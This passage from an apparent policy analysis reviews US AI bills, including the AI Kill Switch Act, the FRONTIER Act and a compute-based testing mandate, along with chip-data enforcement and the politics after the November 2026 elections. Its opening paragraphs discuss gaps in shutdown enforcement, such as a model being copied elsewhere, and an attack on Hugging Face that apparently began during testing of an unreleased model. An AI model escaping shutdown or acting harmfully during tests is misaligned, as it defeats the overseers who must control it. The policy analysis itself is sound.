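Inspectors would know from a chip registry which buildings to visit, and power readings could help them confirm that a cluster had stopped. Neither would show whether the company had started a copy of the model elsewhere.

The bill's shutdown power does not clearly apply to an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed two days before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill. As Broadband Breakfast points out, the bill covers only incidents that happen outside structured testing and systems that are available to outside customers. The attack began during a test and involved an unreleased model. The sponsors would have to change both conditions for the bill to clearly cover accidents of this kind.

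Another bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would make testing itself compulsory. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, want developers that exceed a compute threshold to submit their models to an Energy Department programme before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

| Law or bill | How it identifies developers or systems | What chip or customer data could add |
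|---|---|---|
| SB 53, RAISE Act and SB 315 | Training compute, with extra duties based on revenue | Leads on developers that have not come forward |
| FRONTIER Act | Training compute, then revenue or AI spending for higher tiers | Evidence of when a developer crossed the threshold |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Cost of training compute and revenue from the system | An independent estimate of the cost, and sites to inspect |
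| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Training compute | Earlier warning of models that need testing |

These measures would benefit most from records of who controls large clusters and how long each developer uses them. None of the measures needs location signals or new chip firmware.

### After the November elections

According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in November 2026 and will control both chambers from January. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice. The new majority includes members who want binding rules, and Lieu will be the fourth-ranking House Democrat. Moran will help lead a new bipartisan AI safety caucus of more than two dozen members.

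These numbers make a House vote more likely but don't guarantee a law. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans. Overriding a veto by President Trump would take two-thirds of each chamber, including eleven Republican senators and as many as 31 Republican representatives. Supporters may therefore try to attach rules for developers to the defence bill, as they are doing with the Chip Security Act.

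The elections have also changed the argument about state laws. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as auditing and incident reporting. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a revision that would override only weaker state laws, and Lieu has said he would reject a bill that stopped states from going further. Obernolte has not yet agreed to the changes. Trahan's revision would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

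This could reduce industry support for the bill, because companies that hoped for a single national standard would still have to follow stricter state laws. But they may still prefer the bill, because Democrats gained full control of six more state governments in November, and developers could face more state laws if Congress does nothing.

Democratic committee chairs will be able to act on export controls without new legislation. Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer has promised investigations of Nvidia's leadership and the administration. Committees could request BIS's licensing files and hold hearings on how well it checks chip buyers. They could also ask Commerce why it restricted Anthropic's models in June and what changed before it lifted the controls.
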